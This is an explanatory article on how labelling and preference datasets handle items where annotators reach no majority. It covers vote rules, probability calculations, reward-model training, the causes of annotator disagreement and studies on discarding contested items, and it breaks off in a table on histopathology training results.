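# Handling Items on Which Annotators Reach No Majority in Labelling and Preference Data

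## What it means for annotators to reach no majority

A no-majority item is an item in a labelled dataset, such as a sentence, a medical scan or a pair of chatbot answers, on which no answer received more than half of the votes. People who build datasets often do not want to rely on one person's judgement, so they send each item to several annotators, who usually work without seeing each other's answers. They then reduce the votes to one recorded answer, called the gold label. This is easy when most annotators gave the same answer, but otherwise somebody has to decide what to do with the item.

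Whether annotators reach a majority depends on how many possible answers a question has, as well as on how much they disagree. In a project on abusive online comments, Haber and colleagues (2023) had three of their 14 trained annotators independently judge each of 15,000 comments. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how papers on natural language processing report human annotation, presents the project as an example of thorough reporting. When asked whether a comment contained an attack, all three annotators agreed on 49.4% of comments and split two against one on the rest, so every comment had a majority. They agreed more often, on 70.2% of comments, about which language a comment was in, but that question had more than two possible answers. On 3.9% of comments they gave three different answers, and an expert had to decide.

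Developers use gold labels in three main ways. They train models to reproduce the labels, and they test models by counting how often the model's answer matches the label. They also use the labels to validate LLM judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of AI systems. If a judge matches the human labels often enough, the developer uses it in place of human raters. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a task such as rating the quality of a response has no outside fact to check the label against, so human judgement defines the correct answer. They add that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label some of the time, so even a person would not get a perfect score against it. Items without a majority are the extreme case. If three annotators give three different answers, two of them will be counted as wrong whichever answer goes into the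 dataset.

### Majorities, pluralities and splits

An answer has a majority if more than half of an item's annotators gave it. It has a plurality if it got more votes than any other answer, even if that was half the votes or fewer. A full split is an item with no majority whose leading answers are tied. The table applies these definitions to six vote patterns, where 2-1-1 means that one answer got two votes and two other answers got one each.

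| Votes | Annotators | Share of the leading answer | Does a majority rule give a label? | Does a plurality rule give a label? | Full split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-0 | 3 | 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2-1 | 3 | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1-1-1 | 3 | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 2-2 | 4 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 2-1-1 | 4 | 50% | No | Yes | No |
| 2-2-1 | 5 | 40% | No | No | Yes |

The two rules give different results only on 2-1-1, where the leading answer has exactly half of the votes. They differ more with larger groups. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of news headlines annotated for emotion, had five annotators and accepted any annotation that two of them shared. For one headline, when asked who the emotion was directed at, the five annotators answered "A couple", "None", "A couple", "officials" and "their helicopter". "A couple" became the gold label with 40% of the votes.

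The literature does not use "majority" consistently. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) defines majority voting as taking the label that annotators chose most often, which is a plurality rule, and uses "supermajority" for anything above 50%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a "majority wins" system that also takes the most common label. A dataset with "majority vote" labels may therefore contain labels that most annotators did not choose, so the actual threshold is worth checking.

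"Tie" is also ambiguous. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise risky actions, had three annotators per item and lists 165 unanimous items, 67 with a majority and 11 "ties", where all three annotators disagreed. In preference data, a tie vote is one annotator's judgement that two responses are equally good, so three tie votes out of three are a unanimous result.

A panel of two or more annotators is guaranteed a majority only if it has an odd number of members, the question has exactly two answers, and nobody can abstain. Two annotators either agree or split 1-1. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which presents a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends at least three people because two provide no consensus to compare the model with. Any larger even number can also split equally on a yes/no question. With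 three or more possible answers, a panel of any size can fail to reach a majority, so adding "tie" or "unsure" to a two-way question removes the guarantee even for an odd-sized panel.

Whether annotators reach a majority also depends on how finely the question divides the answers. *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020) presents a dataset of indirect replies to yes/no questions, in which five annotators chose among eight readings of each reply and a gold label needed three votes. No reading got three votes on 8% of the items. The dataset also has a coarser set of labels, which merges "probably yes" with "yes" and "probably no" with "no". Suppose an item has two votes for "yes", two for "probably yes" and one for "no". It has no majority on the fine scale but a 4-1 majority for "yes" on the coarse one. The lack of a majority therefore depends partly on the question and the size of the panel, and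 only partly on the item.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Much of the data used to train chatbots consists of preference pairs, which are two AI responses to the same prompt with a judgement of which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public preference dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date, and the user preferred that reply. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

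Developers use such pairs to train a reward model. They typically take an existing language model and replace its final layer with a component that outputs a single number, the score of a response. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original version.

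The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. The formula doesn't allow for a tie vote, because the probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to one.

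When several people have judged a pair, the standard practice is to train on the majority label, as both *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describe. The data in *Diverging Preferences* include MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could also choose a tie. In one pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could plausibly choose either.

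Preferences diverge, in the sense used here, when annotators prefer opposite responses. They can diverge even when there is a majority, as in a 3-1 vote for A over B. A vote can also have no majority without diverging, as when two annotators choose A and two call it a tie, because nobody prefers B. Zhang and colleagues find diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, but that figure includes pairs where three annotators outvoted one, so it is not the share of pairs with no majority.

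Many interfaces offer no tie option and make annotators pick a side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous votes collected this way cannot distinguish between three explanations for an even split between A and B. Every annotator may be wavering and would answer differently on another day. Half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or none may have a preference, and they chose at random because the interface required an answer. Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help. Asking the same people again would show whether their preferences are stable, and allowing ties or abstentions would show how many people have no preference. Researchers need both to separate all three explanations.

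### What agreement statistics measure

Klie and colleagues examined dataset papers and found that 52% of those with human annotators report some measure of agreement. A typical measure is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators. It takes the share of items on which they gave the same answer, subtracts the share on which they would match by chance given how often each of them uses each answer, and divides the result by its largest possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups.

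Correcting for chance can produce a kappa of 0 even when annotators almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use a remembered preference, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Kappa was 0 because someone who accepts everything would match the other annotator 99.5% of the time anyway.

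An agreement statistic describes a whole dataset and does not measure how many items lack a majority. In the project on abusive comments, Fleiss' kappa for the attack question was only 0.314, although every comment had a majority. *AURA-Eval* reached a higher alpha of 0.742, yet 11 of its 243 items were full splits. These are different coefficients on different tasks, so the two values are not strictly comparable, but they are enough to show that an agreement statistic cannot replace a count of items without a majority.

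### Datasets in which the problem cannot be seen

All of this assumes several votes per item, but many preference datasets have only one. PRISM assigns a single participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same pair. Jha (2026) found this in *Whose Gold?* when trying to use PRISM to compare groups of annotators. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most pairs in the Reddit TL;DR data, a set of summary comparisons, have one annotator, and only a small subset have several. Having one judgement per pair is common enough that *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training reward models, randomly keeps one of MultiPref's four judgements per pair to imitate typical training data.

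When each pair gets only one vote, every pair is formally unanimous, so a pair that would have split four annotators 2-2 looks the same in the dataset as one on which a hundred would have agreed.

Collecting more votes does not help outsiders if the publisher does not release them. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset with at least three annotators per pair, originally included only combined labels. Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual votes released with the help of the datasets' creators. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out the samples with high disagreement.

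### What can be done with the item

Where the votes are available and no answer has a majority, the people building the dataset have five basic choices.

- They can discard the item. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a corrected test set for the meanings of words in context, drops an item if its three reviewers choose three different meanings.
- They can flag it, which means keeping it but marking it or setting it apart. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges of serial drama, holds 21 of 135 pairs in a separate disagreement set because fewer than four of the five annotators favoured the same version. That bar is stricter than a majority, so a 3-2 pair goes there as well.
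- They can have it judged again, by another annotator, an expert or the original group in discussion. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion among teenagers, sent a psychologist the 84 texts on which no label had three of five votes.
- They can force a label by some convention, such as taking the plurality answer or always ranking one answer above another.
- They can keep the distribution of votes as a soft label, so that 2-1-1 becomes 50%, 25% and 25%.

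The convention used to force a label can matter a great deal. Each MultiPref pair has two expert annotators and two crowdworkers. Jha found that the two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs, so the expert label depends on the convention for about half of the dataset. Jha then applied different conventions to the same votes and counted how often the expert and crowdworker labels had opposite winners. Recording every split as a tie gave 2.5%, while a rule that ranks A over B, and B over a tie, gave 29.8%.

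Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34% of the papers where several labels had to be combined into one, and in 8% the paper mentioned extra workers or experts who broke ties. For 46% of the datasets they surveyed, the paper did not make clear how the votes became a label, so readers cannot tell what happened to the items without a majority. Soft labels are rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who used a language model to extract the details from papers published between 2018 and 2025, counted them in 14 of 2,667 annotation tasks, compared with 336 that used a majority vote.

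## Why majorities fail: chance, error, ambiguity and differing tastes

A panel of annotators can miss a majority through bad luck alone. Suppose that 60% of the people who might judge an item would answer A, 30% would answer B and 10% would answer C, and that a project picks three of them at random. They give three different answers if one chooses A, one B and one C. This can happen in six orders, so the probability is

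6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.108

About one item in nine with these shares would therefore end in a 1-1-1 split, although most people would have chosen A.

Five annotators choosing among three answers can miss a majority only by splitting 2-2-1. Any of the three answers can be the one with a single vote, and in each case the votes can arrive in 30 orders. The probability is

30 × (0.6² × 0.3² × 0.1 + 0.6² × 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.3² × 0.1²) = 0.146

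Both calculations use the multinomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of vote counts when annotators vote independently. The probability of no majority is the sum of the probabilities of all sets of counts in which no answer has more than half of the votes. The table gives this probability for four sets of shares.

| Shares of the three answers | No majority among three annotators | No majority among five annotators |
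|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 18.0% | 27.9% |
| Equal | 22.2% | 37.0% |

In three of the four rows, five annotators fail to reach a majority more often than three do, because a majority of five takes three matching votes, while a majority of three takes only two. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the probability of no majority rises to about 17% with eleven annotators and falls to 2% only with about a hundred.

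On a question with only two answers, a panel of four splits 2-2 on 37.5% of items if people are evenly divided, on 34.6% if they are divided 60-40, and still on 15.4% if they are divided 80-20.

Chance also produces majorities that do not exist in the population. When people are equally divided among three answers, three annotators reach a majority 78% of the time. Those items get a gold label like any other, so a project that gives special treatment only to items without a majority will miss most of the items that divide people.

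### Reasoning back from the votes

In practice nobody knows the shares. Given a 1-1-1 split, the probability that one answer has a majority in the wider population depends on what one assumed about the shares before the vote. A simple assumption is a uniform prior, which treats every combination of three shares as equally likely.

These combinations can be drawn as points in a triangle, with unanimous support for one answer at each corner. The points where A has more than half form a smaller triangle at A's corner, with sides half as long and a quarter of the area. The same is true for B and C, so before any votes there is a 75% chance that some answer has a majority.

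A 1-1-1 split shifts probability from lopsided combinations of shares to even ones. Bayes' rule weights each combination by the probability that it would produce the split, which is proportional to the product of the three shares. Each share then follows a Beta(2,4) distribution and has a 6/32, or 18.75%, chance of exceeding one half. Only one answer can have more than half, so the probability that any of them does is the sum of the three chances, about 56%.

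A 1-1-1 vote lowers the chance that some answer has majority support from 75% to 56%, and it doesn't show which answer that would be. After a 2-2-1 split, the chance is 52%. A 1-1-1 vote is much stronger evidence against near-unanimity, since it lowers the chance that some answer has more than 80% support from 12% to 2%.

Under the same prior, the leading answer in a 2-1 vote has only a 50% chance of being the majority answer in the population, and there is a 28% chance that no answer has a majority there. An item that just reached a majority differs fairly little from one that just missed it.

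The uniform prior will be wrong for many datasets. Suppose that 90% of items are easy, with shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and that people are equally divided over the rest. An easy item splits 1-1-1 only 1.35% of the time, but easy items are so common that they make up 35% of all such splits. A split item then has a 35% chance of having a majority in the population, instead of the 56% under the uniform prior. The calculations also assume that annotators vote independently and are drawn at random from the population whose views matter. A small team of trained staff may not meet these assumptions.

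A full split on a single item therefore shows only that people are probably not close to unanimous about it, not that they are evenly divided or that the item is ambiguous.

### Causes that more votes cannot remove

With enough votes, a project could find out whether a majority exists, because random slips tend to cancel out in a large group. But where an unclear question or differing tastes divide people, more votes will not create a majority.

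Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. MultiPref's annotators marked whether they preferred a response slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2's three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the researchers inferred a slight preference from a gap of one point and a significant one from a gap of two or more. They did not count a disagreement as diverging preferences if all the preferences were slight.

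By this definition, preferences diverge in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Both figures include pairs with a majority. In 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs held back for testing, at least one annotator on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

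| Type of cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
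| Refusals | Refusing because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some tasks are unclear, such as the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a server in ordinary prose, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. More annotators would show how many people prefer each response, but would not make either reading wrong.

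The "errors" row covers mistakes in the chatbot's response that some annotators miss or consider minor, as well as careless clicks by annotators. In one pair, the user asked for an efficient algorithm for a number theory problem. One response named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Few people could check either answer. For pairs like this, more votes from the same kind of annotator could produce a solid majority for a wrong answer, so expert annotators would help more than additional votes.

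It is plausible that style matters more than mistakes, but the individual percentages are rough. With 50 pairs per dataset, a figure of 38% is compatible with a true share of about 25% to 50%. The researchers also inferred the causes from reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. When the researchers independently labelled the causes for the same pairs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is only moderate agreement. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, which probably explains why disputes over safety and over two kinds of refusal appear only in MultiPref.

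*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement. For one of the competition's datasets, which covers offensive language, the paper reports that sloppy annotation explains under 1% of the disagreement, missing information about 15%, ambiguity 20%, and subjectivity over 65%.

This breakdown comes from *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, in which Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined 2,574 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. A tweet reading "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" lacks the rest of its thread, so they would put it under missing information. Sarcasm and metaphor count as ambiguity. Subjectivity covers political bias, as well as swearing and threats, which some people find more offensive than others do.

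None of these tweets is a no-majority item. Five crowdworkers had labelled each one as offensive or not offensive, so every tweet had split 3-2 or 4-1. The counts do allow a comparison of close votes with clearer ones:

| Main cause | 3-2 votes (1,518 tweets) | 4-1 votes (1,056 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Ambiguity | 19.9% | 19.0% |
| Missing information | 14.4% | 13.4% |
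| Sloppy annotation | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The two columns are nearly the same except for slips, which mostly appear as one vote against four. This is some indirect evidence that full splits on this kind of question have a similar mix of causes.

The low figure for sloppiness probably won't carry over to less careful projects, because strict checks had already excluded poor crowdworkers from this dataset. The high figure for subjectivity depends partly on judgement, because a linguist assigned the causes by reading the tweets and could infer personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.591. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, but the table counts only the one the first linguist listed first.

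Another dataset in the competition has real 3-3 splits, and their cause is easier to see. Six people, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three in a control group, judged 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Whenever each group was unanimous and the two disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. If these splits were accidents, some should have gone the other way. Leonardelli and colleagues don't give the number of such tweets, and a handful could all go the same way by chance, but the pattern suggests that the two groups applied different standards.

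### Votes without a stable preference

Zhang and colleagues, like Sandri and colleagues, attribute most disagreement to annotators' genuine views or interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues object that some votes may not express a view. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later.

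Responses can be divided into four kinds. A person with a non-attitude has no preference and answers because the task requires it. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording might produce a different answer. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty task or a misreading. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings.

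Their most direct evidence comes from people in PRISM who rated nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to near-identical exchanges, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In an appendix, they count a much larger set of similar pairs and find inconsistency in about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

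The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 had been chosen because their ratings were inconsistent, so these counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

Wording also affected ratings. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 150 prompts, many deliberately borderline, each with 100 ratings of harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

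The paper's abstract also reports that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the details in the appendix support a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent annotators.

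Even 11.3% may overstate the effect of unstable preferences. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some results on borderline prompts. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It is the spread of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about self-harm could score as inconsistent.

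The repeated ratings are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that an even split can come from annotators who waver or have no preference, two of the three explanations that Saravanan and colleagues distinguish. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators have stable preferences in many comparisons, especially those between a clearly good and a clearly bad response. They also leave open whether filtering out unstable votes would produce better reward models.

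### Agreement that a single choice hides

A split over which response is best can also hide agreement that several are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to questions about local issues. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept all three or none.

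Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses each had approval from two or more of the three participants. Only one prompt had no response with majority approval. Yet on 44 prompts, or 41%, responses tied for first place. A project that recorded only the winner would have had to break those ties, although nearly all of these prompts had a response that most participants approved.

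Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people with different cultural outlooks recognise several valid answers. For example, one can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The 79% figure is weak evidence for that interpretation because participants accepted most of the responses they judged (625 of 963, or 65%). If each judgement had an independent 65% chance of being an acceptance, a response would win majority approval 72% of the time, and two or more responses would do so on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct outlooks, but the paper presents only a selection of them.

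The result still shows that the form of the question can create a split. If three annotators find all three responses acceptable but must pick one, they may well split 1-1-1, which looks the same in the data as a three-way conflict.

### Deciding whether disagreement is noise or signal

Kraus and Kroll propose using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is noise or signal. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and signal as disagreement that comes from the nature of the task. Their test places tasks on a three-level scale.

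- Manifest content can be observed directly, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. There is one right answer, so disagreement is noise and the project should resolve it.
- Latent pattern content allows clear instructions but leaves some doubtful cases, such as an image that could show two different things. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, and the project should keep it.
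- Latent projective content requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to identify sexist language. Disagreement is to be expected and belongs in the analysis.

They recommend a small pilot study to find out where a task belongs. In the pilot, researchers check whether each disagreement comes from a flaw in the task, a mistake or a gap in the instructions. They then decide whether clearer instructions would remove it or whether the answer depends on personal judgement.

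This works well at the ends of the scale. There is no reason to keep a distribution of opinions about how often "Susan" appears. It is harder to apply to a particular item, because a subjective task can contain items with a plain answer. In Kraus and Kroll's example, annotators separate factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. Kraus and Kroll expect them to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, but to disagree about a sentence that expresses pity and ends with "Bless them!" A split on the Easter sentence would suggest a mistake, even though the task is subjective. Kraus and Kroll acknowledge that subjective tasks also contain noise, but the type of task does not show which splits are noise.

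Preference pairs are especially difficult because a single vote can mix a factual judgement with a matter of taste, as when one response is more accurate and the other is better written. The pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined had an average of 1.6 causes of disagreement each.

Clearer instructions can also lead annotators to agree on an answer that isn't sensible. Kraus and Kroll recount a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that defined television violence so precisely that its annotators agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. Higher agreement after a change of instructions therefore doesn't prove that the earlier disagreement was noise.

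*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* warns that asking annotators to explain their votes is expensive, and that their stated reasons often don't match how they decided. Asking the same person the same question again avoids the need for explanations. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. If they contradict each other but repeat their own answers, random error is unlikely to be the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

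Asking annotators the same question again cannot show whether they differ in taste or in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each will repeat their answer next month. The instructions need a clearer definition if sharing one would bring the annotators to agree, but more precise instructions won't produce a majority if they would still choose different responses.

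## Discarding or flagging the item

A project that discards every item without a majority removes accidental splits along with real disputes, and it still keeps most of the items that divide people. In the earlier example, 90% of items are easy, with label shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and people are equally divided over the rest. With three annotators, the project would discard 1.35% of the easy items and 22% of the divisive ones, or 3.4% of the dataset. The share of divisive items would fall only from 10% to 8.1%, or to 6.6% with five annotators. The gold labels of the divisive items that remained would be due to chance.

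Discarding items with no majority shifts the remaining data slightly towards easy cases. The shift can matter more for some kinds of item, because the discarded items are not a random sample.

### Which items leave

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) presents 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. Annotators decided whether each tweet leaves a premise of its argument unstated, leaves the conclusion unstated, or does neither. Each tweet has five votes, and about 36 tweets split 2-2-1. Discarding these would remove 17.5% of the tweets whose final label is "conclusion" (the rarest class), 5.7% of those labelled "premise", and none of those labelled "neither" (the most common class).

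Two features of the annotation make the zero less surprising. In a 2-2-1 split over three answers, "neither" has at most two votes, so the filter would remove only tweets that at least three of the five annotators thought left something unstated. Also, for most of the tweets, two of the five votes came from validators who had already seen the other three, so five independent annotators would probably have split more often.

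Whether an item is kept also depends on who annotates it. Under the same guidelines, pairs of annotators agreed 91% of the time in one batch of these tweets and 52% in another. The paper attributes most of this variation to the make-up of the teams. A rule that discards tweets with split votes would therefore remove more from some batches than from others because of team make-up alone.

Discarding can also remove the items on which two groups differ. Among the Brexit tweets described earlier, discarding full splits would remove every tweet that all three Muslim immigrants, but nobody in the control group, considered hateful. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that majority voting and later filtering silence minority views. However, they do not count discarded items, and a majority vote can overrule a minority even when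 no items are discarded.

### How projects discard items

The best-known convention comes from SNLI and MNLI, two datasets for natural language inference. Each item is a pair of sentences, and annotators decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some parts of the datasets have five votes per pair. Pairs without a majority have a special label, −1, and users commonly filter them out (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021, *Embracing Ambiguity*). The MNLI release marks them with a dash.

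The filter removes under 2% of the pairs in SNLI's development and test sets and MNLI's two development sets. Each set began with 10,000 pairs, of which between 9,815 and 9,842 have a gold label. Many more pairs only just qualify for a gold label. In one MNLI development set, 1,599 pairs have exactly three matching votes out of five, while about 185 have no majority.

Other researchers later collected 100 votes on each of those 1,599 pairs for the ChaosNLI dataset. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, report that the leading answer got fewer than 60 votes on 604 pairs. They also looked for the causes of disagreement in 60 MNLI pairs without a majority and 50 more with a bare majority. The mix of causes was roughly the same as in the 400 bare-majority pairs they had examined before, and they needed no new categories. This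 is some of the little direct evidence on real no-majority items, and it suggests that items split 3-2 and items split 2-2-1 are not two different kinds of item.

A lack of majority is often one of several reasons for dropping an item. Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, built an inference dataset from sentences in computer science papers. They labelled pairs automatically by the phrase that links the two sentences, such as "therefore", and deleted the phrase. Three experts then judged the pairs meant for testing and development, and could mark a pair as unclear. About 3% of these pairs had no consensus and got no gold label. The researchers dropped them, along with pairs whose gold label differed from the automatic one. Of 6,992 pairs, 6,153 remained. Pairs without consensus made up only about a quarter of the 839 dropped, which were 12% of the total. The final test set is weighted towards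 pairs whose relation is recognisable without the linking phrase. The 127,320 training pairs kept their automatic labels and went through neither filter.

Some projects require more than a majority to keep an item. For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,901 short test cases for hate speech detectors, each meant to be clearly hateful or clearly not. Five annotators judged each case. The researchers dropped 22 cases because fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, even though five votes between two answers had given every case a majority.

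The researchers had generated most of the cases from templates, by inserting the names of seven groups into sentences such as "I hate [IDENTITY]". Dropping a sentence about one group but keeping it for the others would have left some groups with fewer tests, so the researchers removed every case that shared a template with one that failed the check. They removed 173 cases in all, including nearly seven extra for each one that failed, which left 3,728.

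HateCheck also excluded some material before collecting any votes. It does not test humour, because its interviews and earlier research showed no broad agreement on whether hateful jokes count as hate speech. Counts of discarded items leave out such cases because they were never written.

*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborns, describes the even stricter practice of keeping only the stretches of a brain recording on which all raters agree. According to the paper, this shrinks the dataset and may remove informative stretches.

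### Training with and without contested items

Several older experiments tested whether models learn better without items that divided annotators. The experiments used questions with two possible answers, and nearly all the items classed as contested had a narrow or estimated majority, so the results are indirect evidence about items without a majority.

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five votes on whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. Sandri and colleagues later drew on this collection for their study of causes. To train BERT, a small language model from 2018, Leonardelli's team made three sets of 900 tweets, one with unanimous votes, one with 4-1 votes and one with 3-2 votes. Each set was divided equally between offensive and inoffensive tweets and among the same three topics.

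The table gives the resulting F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. The highest possible score is 1.

| Votes on the training tweets | Number of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4-1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3-2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4-1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and 3-2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
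| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Adding tweets on which annotators split 3-2 to the unanimous ones made the model worse, although it doubled the training data. Adding them to the 1,800 clearer tweets lowered the score by only 0.01, which may be noise because the scores have no error margins.

The 3-2 labels were still better than random ones. When the researchers replaced them with coin flips, the score for the 3-2 tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505, and the score for all three sets fell from 0.745 to 0.719. This matters for projects that settle full splits at random. In this experiment, leaving out the contested tweets worked slightly better than keeping their majority labels, and clearly better than giving them random labels.

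The agreement level of the test tweets mattered more. A model trained on the 1,800 clearer tweets scored 0.860 on unanimous test tweets, 0.768 on 4-1 tweets and 0.574 on 3-2 tweets. A model trained on 3-2 tweets did no better on the 3-2 test tweets, scoring 0.567.

The low scores on 3-2 tweets partly reflect the test labels. Suppose that 60% of people would call a tweet offensive and that its five annotators split 3-2. The probability that the three are on the side of the wider majority is

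(0.6³ × 0.4²) / (0.6³ × 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.4³) = 0.6

Even a model that always predicted what most people think would match only 60% of the labels on such tweets. Removing these tweets from a test set therefore raises scores without improving any model.

*A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison on 3,152 images of colon growths. Seven pathologists judged whether each growth was benign or precancerous, and they split 4-3 on about 17% of the images. The researchers trained an image classifier on different parts of the data and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random precancerous image above a random benign one.

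| Votes on the training images | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7-0 only | 79.9% | 0.8 |
| 6-1 only | 83.1% | 0.6 |
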